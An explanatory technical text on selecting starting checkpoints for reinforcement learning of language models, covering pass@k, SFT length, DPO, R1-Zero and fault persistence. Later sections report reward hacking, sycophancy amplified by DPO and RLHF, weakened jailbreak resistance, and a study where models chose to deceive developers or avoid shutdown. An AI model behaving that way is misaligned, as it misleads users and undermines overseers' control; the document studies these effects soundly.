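Policy A would rank above policy B on an SFT leaderboard, but GRPO gets no learning signal from A because each group of completions for a problem is either all correct or all wrong. If B has a 3-in-8 chance of success on each sample, about 83% of its groups of four will contain both correct and incorrect completions. Reinforcement learning can then make the correct ones more frequent on every problem.

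Kang and colleagues used $k=64$, estimated from 256 samples per problem. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure, taken before reinforcement learning, and the final result. A value of 1 would mean the measure ranked the candidates in the right order.

| What varied between SFT models | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training, Llama | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
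| Amount of training, Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples, Llama | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples, Mistral | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Pass@1 was a fair guide, and pass@64 was a much better one. Each setting had only 10 to 17 SFT models, so the exact figures are uncertain. Pass@64 was less reliable for predicting the final score itself. When the team fitted a line to half the Mistral models that differed in amount of training and used it to predict the other half, pass@64 explained 57% of the variation on average, compared with 29% for pass@1 and 79% for held-out loss.

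The choice of SFT method can create the same conflict between the two measures. *PriFT* (2026) compares ordinary SFT with DFT, a variant that reweights tokens during training. DFT produced a stronger model before reinforcement learning, but that model gained less from it, especially on pass@16. The paper's explanation is that the reweighting concentrates probability on a narrower set of solutions.

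Pass@k works poorly when answers are easy to guess. A model choosing at random on four-option questions would have a pass@64 of almost 100%. The measure works better when answers are long or unusual, or when somebody checks the reasoning in a sample of the successes.

### Held-out loss

The other predictor, held-out loss, needs no sampling. It measures how low a probability the model assigns to demonstrations it didn't train on. The loss for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, while one with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6.

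Accuracy and held-out loss can rise together when a model trains on the same solutions many times. The model may become very confident in one way of solving a problem, so it gets the answer right more often but gives very little probability to a held-out solution that takes another route. Reinforcement learning is then less likely to explore those other routes. Kang and colleagues found that the loss rose and eventually shot up as they repeated the data, and that models with a higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning.

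A developer can use held-out loss to compare checkpoints trained on the same data, but not to choose between datasets. A model trained on short solutions may have a high loss on long ones simply because they differ from its training data, which is why half of the held-out loss column in the table is empty.

The loss can also fail to show that SFT has gone on too long. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), late SFT updates to a 3-billion-parameter model for wireless-signal mathematics mostly made it fit the training data more closely without improving the held-out loss. Starting reinforcement learning from the final checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than starting from an earlier one. The team attributed this to less variety in the model's completions and used an intermediate checkpoint for the rest of its experiments.

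That case shows a risk in a common stopping rule. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends ending SFT when the loss and the share of correctly predicted tokens level off. In its example, the loss falls from 1.286 to 0.307 and token accuracy rises from 75.4% to 93.3%. The rule is a sensible way to confirm that the model has learned the format, but the best starting checkpoint may come before the curves clearly flatten, so earlier checkpoints are worth keeping.

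A small rise in held-out loss isn't a reason to reject a checkpoint, though. InstructGPT's supervised models began to overfit by this measure after one epoch, but starting PPO from models trained for two epochs still gave good results.

### How little is too little?

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested the lower limit of supervised training with a toy task. Three small language models learned two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit (keeping only the last digit of the sum). The first operation turns 58214 into 82145, and the second turns that into 12145. The test problems required chains of two to four operations, and a completion earned a reward only if every step was correct.

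After SFT on the separate operations, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly. But none solved any of the 150 held-out chains in 64 attempts per chain, and GRPO left two of the three models at zero. Adding 100 worked chains to the SFT data gave Qwen3-1.7B, one of those two, a pass@1 of 6% and a pass@64 of 18%. Reinforcement learning then raised its pass@1 to 45%. With 300 worked chains, its pass@1 was 75% before reinforcement learning and 99% after.

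The third model, Gemma-3-1B, also had no held-out successes after learning only the separate operations, yet GRPO raised its pass@1 to 48% on average. Qu found in the training logs that, before reinforcement learning, the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 samples. If the same share of held-out prompts were solvable, a test of 150 would find none about 64% of the time. A pass@k of zero on a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning will fail. Testing a larger sample of the training prompts is safer.

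*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar threshold, also for models that must combine separately taught skills. Reinforcement learning started from checkpoints saved between 1,000 and 4,000 steps of SFT. Its final results improved sharply at about 2,000 steps, although the SFT model's own scores had risen only moderately. Later checkpoints remained good starting points, which is evidence that long SFT does not always harm the reinforcement learning that follows.

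### How much is too much?

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) gives a clear example of early checkpoints doing better. The team built a simulated app in which a model is given a screen and must click through to another page. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, with SFT on the app's screens and routes for one to five epochs. They then used GRPO to train it to choose the next click, with automatic rewards for the type of action, the position of the click, the choice of icon and the output format.

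The model with one epoch of SFT began reinforcement learning with the lowest reward of the five, but it learned fastest and settled at the highest reward. The team attributes this to its behaviour being more varied and easier to change. The comparison uses reward during training, so it doesn't show that this model would also have been best at reaching unfamiliar pages.

A single epoch was far too little in a harder task. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SFT examples from GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, to teach a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to run Python code while working through maths problems. The researchers started reinforcement learning after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of SFT, and the runs that started after 1 and 16 epochs eventually collapsed.

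After one epoch of supervised training, the model called the tool often but badly. It repeated checks, got stuck in loops and reached the length limit before answering, and rewarding only final answers made these problems worse. The failure of the epoch 16 model is more surprising, because it had a higher pass@1 than the epoch 8 model.

Cheng and colleagues traced that failure to a mismatch between two programs. Developers often sample completions with one program and compute the updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. A larger gap makes the updates less reliable, and the gap was about five times as large for the epoch-16 model as for the epoch-8 model. They suspect that the epoch-16 model had begun to copy quirks of GPT-OSS-120B. They recommend choosing a checkpoint by pass@k and completion length instead of training loss.

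Three checkpoints of one model are too few to establish that rule, and the starting policy wasn't the only cause of instability. Training also collapsed when the team made four updates from each batch of completions, and making only one fixed it. A developer whose run collapses should check the algorithm's settings as well as the SFT checkpoint.

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same general pattern, in which several epochs help when SFT is the last stage, but an earlier checkpoint can be a better starting point when reinforcement learning follows. The right number of epochs differs between projects because an epoch might be a thousand examples or a million, and because tasks differ in how much the model has to learn before it can succeed at all.

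### Starting after DPO

Many recent pipelines add direct preference optimization (DPO) between SFT and reinforcement learning. DPO trains the policy on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The developer can then start reinforcement learning from either the SFT or the DPO checkpoint.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, compared starting reinforcement learning from an SFT model and from a DPO model. Both runs reached the same level of verifiable reward, but the SFT run moved further in KL divergence to get there, and the stronger starting model usually did better on test sets. The institute repeated the comparison for *Olmo 3* (2025), giving the SFT and DPO versions of its 7-billion-parameter model 1,000 steps of the same reinforcement learning. The SFT start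 caught up on tasks the training targeted directly, such as the maths benchmark Omega, and came close on AIME 2025, a maths competition, but it didn't overtake the DPO start on any evaluation.

Much of Olmo 3's preference data paired an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training on the contrast between the two answers with DPO still improved Olmo 3 after imitating the larger model's answers had stopped helping. DPO on other kinds of pairs might not improve the starting policy as much.

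*Thomson* (2026), a report on another model with DPO stages before reinforcement learning, tests the starting policy with a measure that also suits RLHF. Its team extended pass@k to graded rewards by asking for the expected highest reward among $k$ completions. With $n$ rewards sorted from lowest, $r_{(1)}$, to highest, $r_{(n)}$, the estimate is

$$\text{reward@}k=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{i-1}{k-1}\,r_{(i)}.$$

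For the four career completions that scored 3, 1, 1 and −1, reward@1 is the average, 1. Of the six possible pairs, three have a highest score of 3 and three have a highest score of 1, so reward@2 is 2. DPO raised reward@k for every value of $k$ the team tried, in every group of held-out tasks. By this measure, DPO made good answers more common without making the best ones harder to find.

Meta came to a different view when it trained Llama 4. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that SFT and DPO could over-constrain the model and limit its exploration during reinforcement learning, particularly in reasoning, coding and maths. Meta removed more than half of its SFT data because it was too easy, and 95% for the largest model, Behemoth. For Llama 4 Maverick, it ran light SFT on the harder examples, then reinforcement learning, and then light DPO.

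Meta published no comparison of the two orders, so the evidence from *Olmo 3* is stronger. The two findings may still be compatible. A run much longer than 1,000 steps would depend more on exploration and could favour a less constrained start. Meta's preference pairs may also have narrowed the model more than the Olmo pairs did.

Starting from a DPO model can also introduce faults that benchmark averages don't show. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The preference pairs made from a large and a small model raised the rate more than pairs judged by GPT did.

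*Tulu 3* reports a similar loss in safety. The 8-billion-parameter model's average safety score was 93.1 after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after reinforcement learning. On one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, the score fell from 88.3 to 69.7 and then to 62.0. Rewarding a model for solving maths problems does not train it to recover its refusals. An RLHF stage might do so, but only if its prompts include requests the model should refuse and its reward model scores refusals above compliant answers.

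In *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the first attempt at DPO converged normally but scored below the SFT checkpoint on benchmarks. The model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. A mechanism for spreading the work evenly among the experts had changed the top choice of expert for 54% of tokens. With the mechanism off, the top choice changed for 5% of tokens, and DPO improved the model's answers while preserving its reasoning.

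### Picking a checkpoint

Most of this evidence comes from verifiable rewards, often in mathematics and with no KL penalty. It supports the following procedure best when the reward is an automatic check:

1. Save checkpoints throughout SFT, including some from the first epoch. If there is a DPO stage, keep its checkpoints as further candidates.
2. Among checkpoints trained on the same data, drop any that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another.
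3. Sample completions from the remaining candidates on several hundred of the prompts meant for reinforcement learning, and compare pass@k. A sensible $k$ is roughly the number of completions that training will draw for each prompt. In Kang and colleagues' runs this was 48, from 16 completions in each of three passes.
4. Read some of the completions. Look for answers that run too long or break off, and for faults that the reward won't correct, such as agreeing with a user's mistakes.
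5. Run reinforcement learning from the best two or three candidates for long enough to catch a collapse. Early reward is a poor basis for choosing between healthy runs, since the model that improves fastest at first may not finish highest.

The sampling takes little compute compared with a full run. Drawing 64 completions for each of 300 prompts takes 19,200 completions per checkpoint, the same number Kang and colleagues drew for just 400 questions over three passes of training.

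For RLHF, reward@k can replace pass@k, with $k$ chosen in the same way. InstructGPT's PPO stage sampled about 256,000 completions for 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt, so a good answer that turns up once in 64 samples would rarely have appeared for a given prompt. But the reward model is most likely to have overrated the completion it scores highest out of many. People, or a separate, stronger reward model, should therefore judge the top-scoring completions before a developer trusts the comparison.

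A developer who switches from an SFT start to a DPO start should also recheck the reward model on the new policy's completions, and collect new comparisons if the reward model's accuracy has dropped. If two lightly trained SFT checkpoints perform similarly after these checks, InstructGPT's comparison suggests that either will work.

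## Can reinforcement learning start from a raw pretrained model?

Reinforcement learning can start from a raw pretrained model if the model already produces some good completions when suitably prompted and the reward stays reliable over a long run. Competition maths meets both conditions for a strong base model. Open-ended requests meet them less well, and the most direct comparison using a learned preference reward still favours a short SFT stage first.

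### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company DeepSeek presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The team applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. They skipped SFT because they suspected that human-written reasoning would limit what the model explored.

A fixed template replaced part of what SFT does. It described a conversation between a user and an assistant who reasons first and then answers, and it specified the tags that enclose each part. The question came next, followed by "Assistant:". A reply is the most likely continuation of such a text, so even a model that only predicts text will often attempt one.

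The reward gave equal weight to two checks. One compared the final answer with a known answer, or ran code against test cases, and the other checked that the model had used the tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

Each step used 16 completions for each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million completions. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The starting accuracy helps explain why this worked, because if the model solves a question 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 completions contains at least one correct answer about 93% of the time. The KL penalty was also weak, with $\beta$ at 0.001, and the team replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point.

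Two smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, had failed to improve meaningfully on AIME in earlier attempts. They tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek concluded that this kind of training needs a large base model. In its later experiment, however, Qwen2-Math-7B, a small base model specialised in maths, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for its instruction-tuned counterpart. Suitable pretraining can apparently make up partly for a model's small size.

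### Why DeepSeek put SFT back

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read, and its reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese. A reward for correct final answers does not penalize either fault. R1-Zero was also weak at writing and open-domain questions, which its training did not cover.

The team therefore collected thousands of "cold-start" examples for the released model, DeepSeek-R1. They sampled R1-Zero's solutions, kept those that were correct and readable, and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more conversational style. Human annotators provided examples of the style and checked the results. *DeepSeek-R1* says the main motive was to make a better product for users. The team fine-tuned the base model on these examples and ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. That reward slightly lowered performance in a test on a smaller model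 but stopped the language mixing from getting worse.

A larger round of SFT followed, using about 800,000 examples, of which roughly 200,000 were unrelated to reasoning. The last stage of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows the model's results across these stages. IFEval tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, such as a length limit, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a GPT-4 model to compare answers to general requests.

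| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 46.6 | 24.7 | 77.9 |
| Base model after cold-start SFT | 71.7 | 50.1 | 59.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0 | 55.8 | 74.0 |
| After the larger round of SFT | 78.1 | 62.1 | 78.1 |
| R1, after the final stage | 83.3 | 87.6 | 79.8 |

Training on a few thousand examples was enough to beat R1-Zero easily on both measures of general use. It also produced most of the improvement over the base model on AIME, although R1-Zero had to be trained first to generate the solutions. The largest gain on AlpacaEval came in the final stage, the only one with preference rewards. DeepSeek used those rewards for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. That score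 was based on DeepSeek-V3's judgements of pairs of answers, so this is evidence about learned rewards in general more than about human feedback.

### Starting before pretraining has finished

DeepSeek had no matching run with ordinary SFT before the same reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on a small scale. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they trained one model with GRPO alone, one with SFT alone, and one with SFT followed by GRPO, continuing each run until it stopped improving. SFT used one worked solution per problem, while GRPO's reward depended only on the final answer and format.

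Direct reinforcement learning on a checkpoint pretrained on 4 billion tokens raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from about 2% to 18%. That is about a fifth of the 20 billion or so pretraining tokens that a common rule of thumb recommends for a model of this size. With 10 billion or more tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement learning matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning, even though the model had never seen a worked solution.

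The early result depended on the random seed: between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, and the 18% comes from one that succeeded. Bansal and colleagues show two runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint whose training rewards looked nearly identical, even though one learned to solve problems and the other collected little more than the reward for correct formatting.

Direct reinforcement learning also stayed behind the full pipeline throughout pretraining on the harder problems in MATH. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores but did not close the gap. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining helped much more, and direct reinforcement learning then matched SFT alone. Some of that text was conversational solutions to MATH-style problems, which are similar to SFT data.

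The case for skipping SFT is strongest when good demonstrations are scarce. In the main comparison, SFT used one worked solution per problem, but the dataset had about 23. When SFT used all of them, SFT followed by reinforcement learning had the best accuracy on single attempts, and SFT alone beat direct reinforcement learning when the model had 8 or 32 attempts.

Bansal and colleagues also tested each model on six benchmarks outside maths. SFT lowered the average score by 4 to 8 percentage points, while direct reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. The SFT data contained only maths, so a broad instruction dataset might not cause the same loss. The learning rate could also have contributed, since it was 40 times as high for SFT as for reinforcement learning. Still, a developer with a small, specialised set of demonstrations has good reason to test general abilities before and after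 SFT.

The team also tried averaging an SFT update and a reinforcement learning update at every step, with both computed from the same weights. This preserved general abilities and, among the methods that used one solution per problem, gave the best results with 32 attempts. On single attempts, it was less accurate than either SFT or direct reinforcement learning.

### Does reinforcement learning sharpen or expand?

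A base model is a more attractive start if reinforcement learning can take it beyond what it can already do. Researchers disagree about how much this happens, and most base their arguments on pass@k. Sharpening means that training improves pass@1 but leaves pass@k at large $k$ unchanged or lower, while expansion means that it improves both.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 16%, and its average pass@128 is about 96%, because the model usually solves even the harder problem within 128 attempts. If training raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to 0.1%, average pass@1 rises to about 48%, while average pass@128 falls to about 56%.

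*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small $k$, but their starting models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$.

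Lucky guesses don't seem to account for the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it could solve, and for 24 of 25 problems they found at least one answer with valid reasoning. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, which is consistent with training having mainly selected among solutions the base model could already write. By contrast, SFT on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every $k$ they compared.

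In Bansal and colleagues' model, reinforcement learning after SFT raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32, while reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint without SFT raised both. They suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so the model had little left to discover during reinforcement learning. If so, the sharpening in earlier studies comes from the SFT stage.

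That explanation doesn't fit Yue and colleagues' maths results very well, because those runs started from base models with no SFT stage. Part of the difference may come from how many attempts each team sampled. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and many of the crossovers Yue and colleagues found took more than that. A weak 1-billion-parameter model also has far more room to improve at $k=32$ than a 32-billion-parameter one.

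From 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, the full pipeline and direct reinforcement learning also reached about the same pass@32 on GSM8K, although the terms "sharpening" and "expansion" suggest a larger difference. In the full pipeline, SFT raised pass@32 substantially and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. The last stage therefore counts as sharpening if the final model is compared with the SFT model, but not if it is compared with the pretrained model.

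Other evidence points to causes besides SFT. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three algorithms starting from the same small instruction-tuned model. GRPO and the related RLOO moved most training problems towards success rates of 0% or 100%, while the paper's own method kept a broad spread. Starting from an instruction-tuned model therefore doesn't make sharpening inevitable. In a small test on Qwen3-14B, *What Broke & Why* found the usual crossover. Reinforcement learning added 2.1 points at pass@1 and about 4.8 points from pass@4 to pass@16, but the original model scored higher at pass@64.

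Rewarding success on a task can also improve a model more than sharpening alone. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared two uses of reinforcement learning on three small instruction-tuned models. One only made the model's likely answers likelier, and the other also rewarded success on the task. Pure sharpening brought limited gains and was prone to instability, while adding the task reward made training stable and the improvements much larger.

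Qu argues that the answer depends on what the starting model can do. If complete solutions already appear in its samples, reinforcement learning mostly makes them more common. If the model has the separate skills but rarely combines them, training may produce solutions that were practically absent before. If the skills themselves are missing, more supervised data is the better remedy. This seems the most useful way to frame the debate when choosing a starting policy, since a developer can check which case applies by sampling from the model.

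### How raw is a base model?

A model released as "base" may have seen many questions and answers. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 maths questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time without a template. The Llama and DeepSeek models tried most often when given a template, and DeepSeek-V3-Base tried least often without one.

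Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included chat-style questions and answers, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the model learned from them as continuous text. If so, skipping SFT with such a model mostly means that its developer already did something similar during pretraining. The right template also differs between models. On five maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% with no template and 0.0% with the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning can repair this mismatch, but the early part of the run then recovers an ability the model already had.

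Liu and colleagues call DeepSeek-V3-Base nearly a pure base model. DeepSeek pretrained it on ordinary web pages and e-books, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Liu and colleagues found that the base model already generated text questioning its own reasoning, a behavior that many people had credited to R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the pretraining mix included FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions.

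This may be why added SFT sometimes hurts. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) fine-tuned a base model on OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction dataset, and started reinforcement learning on maths from several checkpoints. More SFT steps led to worse results. Ten steps did some harm but left the average close to that of the untouched base model. Similarly, Kang and colleagues found that most SFT recipes for Qwen3-4B-Base did no better than reinforcement learning alone. Both studies concern maths with automatic checks, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports the best result within only 100 iterations, so neither shows that a general assistant would be better off without SFT.

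### Prompts in place of SFT

Researchers used pretrained models with well-chosen prompts before R1-Zero. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 on human preferences without first teaching it to follow instructions. They chose tasks that suited a text predictor, such as continuing a passage in a positive tone. For summaries, they placed "TL;DR:" after an article, because it often precedes a summary on the web. This approach was hard to extend to a general assistant because some requests, such as one for five ideas about career enthusiasm, have no equally reliable cue.

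Anthropic's researchers found a more general substitute in 2021. They wrote a long prompt containing example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A pretrained model that reads this prompt before a new question tends to continue in the same manner. But the prompt takes up space in every conversation, so they trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there, a method called context distillation. It minimises

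$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid C,x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $C$ is the fixed prompt, $x$ is the text that follows it, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used this method to prepare Anthropic's models for RLHF. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the distillation loss fell very low because the model was only learning to reproduce its own prompted behaviour. The method is much cheaper than collecting demonstrations because nobody has to write an answer to each question. However, it adds little that the prompted model couldn't already do, whereas a demonstration can show the model a better answer than any it would have written. R1-Zero's template has a similar role to Anthropic's prompt, but it stays in the input during training.

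### Requests with no answer key

R1-Zero's approach is harder to apply to RLHF. A base model has to change more than an instruction-tuned one to become a good assistant, and a learned reward is less reliable than an answer key when the model changes that much.

Reinforcement learning can still work from a raw pretrained model. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained two base models with GRPO on about 7,500 real user requests, using a public reward model trained on human preferences. A short template prompted the models to reason before answering. For comparison, they also applied reinforcement learning to the same base models after first fine-tuning them on answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for 6,000 other prompts. The table shows the average score on three chat benchmarks, one of which allows negative scores.

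| Base model | Untrained | Reinforcement learning alone | SFT alone | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −28.7 | 15.6 | 11.5 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −20.8 | 29.0 | 18.8 | 34.7 |

With reinforcement learning alone, both models outscored their developers' own instruction-tuned versions, which scored 10.1 and 23.1. The reward model was therefore good enough to guide a base model away from poor completions, which was far from guaranteed. But 6,000 demonstrations more than doubled Llama's final score. Qwen gained much less from them, as one would expect if its pretraining had already taught it some of what the demonstrations teach.

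The pattern also held for ordinary RLHF, in which the models answered without reasoning first. SFT raised the final score from 9.8 to 32.1 for Llama and from 23.5 to 31.0 for Qwen.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from giving reinforcement learning an easier start. The demonstrations came from a much stronger model, so SFT could also have taught a style that the automated judges scored highly. On a creative writing benchmark, Llama scored 75.1 after SFT alone and 49.0 after reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning after SFT raised the score only to 80.9, so most of the advantage over reinforcement learning alone came from imitation. A test with demonstrations written by the prompted base model itself would separate the two effects.

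A few thousand good demonstrations cost little compared with the rest of the pipeline, so a developer building a general assistant would need a specific reason to leave them out. One reason would be that the domain has reliable checks but few worked solutions. Another would be that the base model already answers the intended prompts well, which the developer can check before training by sampling a few hundred responses with and without a template.

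## Which faults of the starting policy survive training?

A starting policy may have habits that pass@k on maths problems doesn't measure, such as agreeing with users' mistakes, referring difficult questions to someone else, or favouring one side on immigration. Reinforcement learning removes some habits and strengthens others. In theory, the outcome depends on whether the reward model scores responses that show the habit higher or lower than what the policy would otherwise have written.

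### What the objective does to a fault

Suppose that 5% of a starting policy's answers to some prompt agree with a false claim the user has made. Suppose also that the reference policy is a copy of the starting policy, that all the agreeing answers get one score, and that all the other answers get another. The optimum derived earlier multiplies the odds of agreeing, which start at 1 to 19, by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the agreeing answers' score minus the other answers' score. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the results are:

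| Score of the faulty answers | Odds multiplied by | Fault rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 lower | 0.0067 | 0.035% |
| The same | 1 | 5% |
| 0.1 higher | 148 | 89% |

Faults that labelers don't notice belong in the middle row. Training may improve the answers in every other respect and still leave one in twenty agreeing with the false claim.

Very little bias is enough, at this $\beta$, to turn an occasional fault into the usual answer, as in the bottom row. If the reward model's scores are on the scale of the loss used to train it, a gap of 0.1 means that labelers choose the agreeing answer only about 52.5% of the time.

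Real scores vary within each group, so a comparison of averages can give the wrong direction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.) If $p$ is the fault's rate in the starting policy and $p_\star$ its rate at the optimum, their result amounts to

$$\frac{p_\star}{1-p_\star}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{fault}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{no fault}\big]},$$

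with both averages taken over the starting policy's completions. The exponential gives the highest-scoring completions most of the weight. Imagine that nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.1 below the rest, while one in ten is charming enough to score 0.2 above. On average the agreeing answers score 0.07 lower, but the optimum still raises them from 5% to 99%.

Real training stops short of the optimum, and how far short depends on whether it is making a fault more or less common. In the earlier simplified model with one adjustable logit, with a score gap of 0.1 in either direction, raising the fault's frequency from 5% to 50% takes less than a third as long as cutting it from 5% to 1%. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% takes more than ten times as long as the cut from 5% to 1%, because the policy samples the fault too rarely to learn much from it. After a run of ordinary length, the policy can therefore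 still occasionally show a fault that the reward model scores low.

### A support agent that kept declining to answer

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to handle customers' questions about a company's referral programmes. After looking up records and rules, the agent could answer, ask for clarification, hand the conversation to a human operator, or leave the referral scenario.

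The same GRPO training was run from two starting policies. One was the released model Qwen3.6-27B, and the other was that model after SFT on sessions that a teacher model, GPT-5.5, had produced on real conversations. The reward came from language models' judgements, mainly of whether the evidence the agent retrieved supported its claims and whether its answer covered verified facts from a human operator's reply.

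The table gives results on 500 held-out conversations. Intent match is the share of outcomes that a judge model rated as addressing the customer's need. The last column is the share of text answers that another judge flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules.

| Model | Gave a text answer | Intent match | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf model | 72.3% | 89.0% | 68.6% |
| Teacher-trained model | 60.2% | 80.4% | 13.6% |
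| Off-the-shelf model after GRPO | 88.9% | 71.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher-trained model after GRPO | 77.0% | 74.2% | 9.4% |

GRPO raised both models' answer rates by about 17 points, so the gap between them barely changed, from 12.1 points to 11.9. The gap in flagged answers fell from 55 points to less than one. The reward depended directly on unsupported claims, and the starting policy had almost no effect on these after training. The reward was a much looser guide to when a model should answer, since some handoffs and exits could also earn credit.

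Stoianov and colleagues hypothesize that SFT passed on some of the teacher's preferences about how to respond and where to send the customer, and that GRPO only partly revised them. That is plausible, but their other results suggest that the low answer rate came from filtering the teacher's sessions. The teacher, GPT-5.5, answered 70.9% of the time, and a model trained on its unfiltered sessions answered 70.5%. The rate fell to 60.2% only when the team removed sessions whose text answers contained hallucinations but kept those that ended in a handoff or an exit, which raised the proportion of examples of not answering.

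The team also trained without a KL penalty, in which case the optimum depends only on the reward, as long as the starting policy gives every answer some probability. The penalty therefore can't explain why the gap persisted. More likely, training ended before the policy reached that optimum. It ran for only 40 steps, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

After training, the agent that started from the off-the-shelf model answered more often, while the one that started from the teacher-trained model had a slightly higher intent match. The company deployed the first agent.

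### Attitudes from pretraining

Habits can enter a model long before SFT. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. The baseline used ordinary web text. A second model used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were also trained on synthetic articles, stories and papers about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in the text for one model and badly in the text for the other. This synthetic text made up about 1% of the training tokens.

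The team then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The baseline chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour 51%, and the model trained on extra stories of good behaviour 9%. The good-behaviour stories still lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on scenarios for which the team had written no matching documents.

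All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt specifying a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the baseline still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in their SFT and DPO data mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking by the model. The model could therefore learn little about these scenarios from the later training, much as it would if a reward model scored a fault the same as a good answer. The team trained one model per condition and didn't use reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show what RLHF with relevant prompts would have done.

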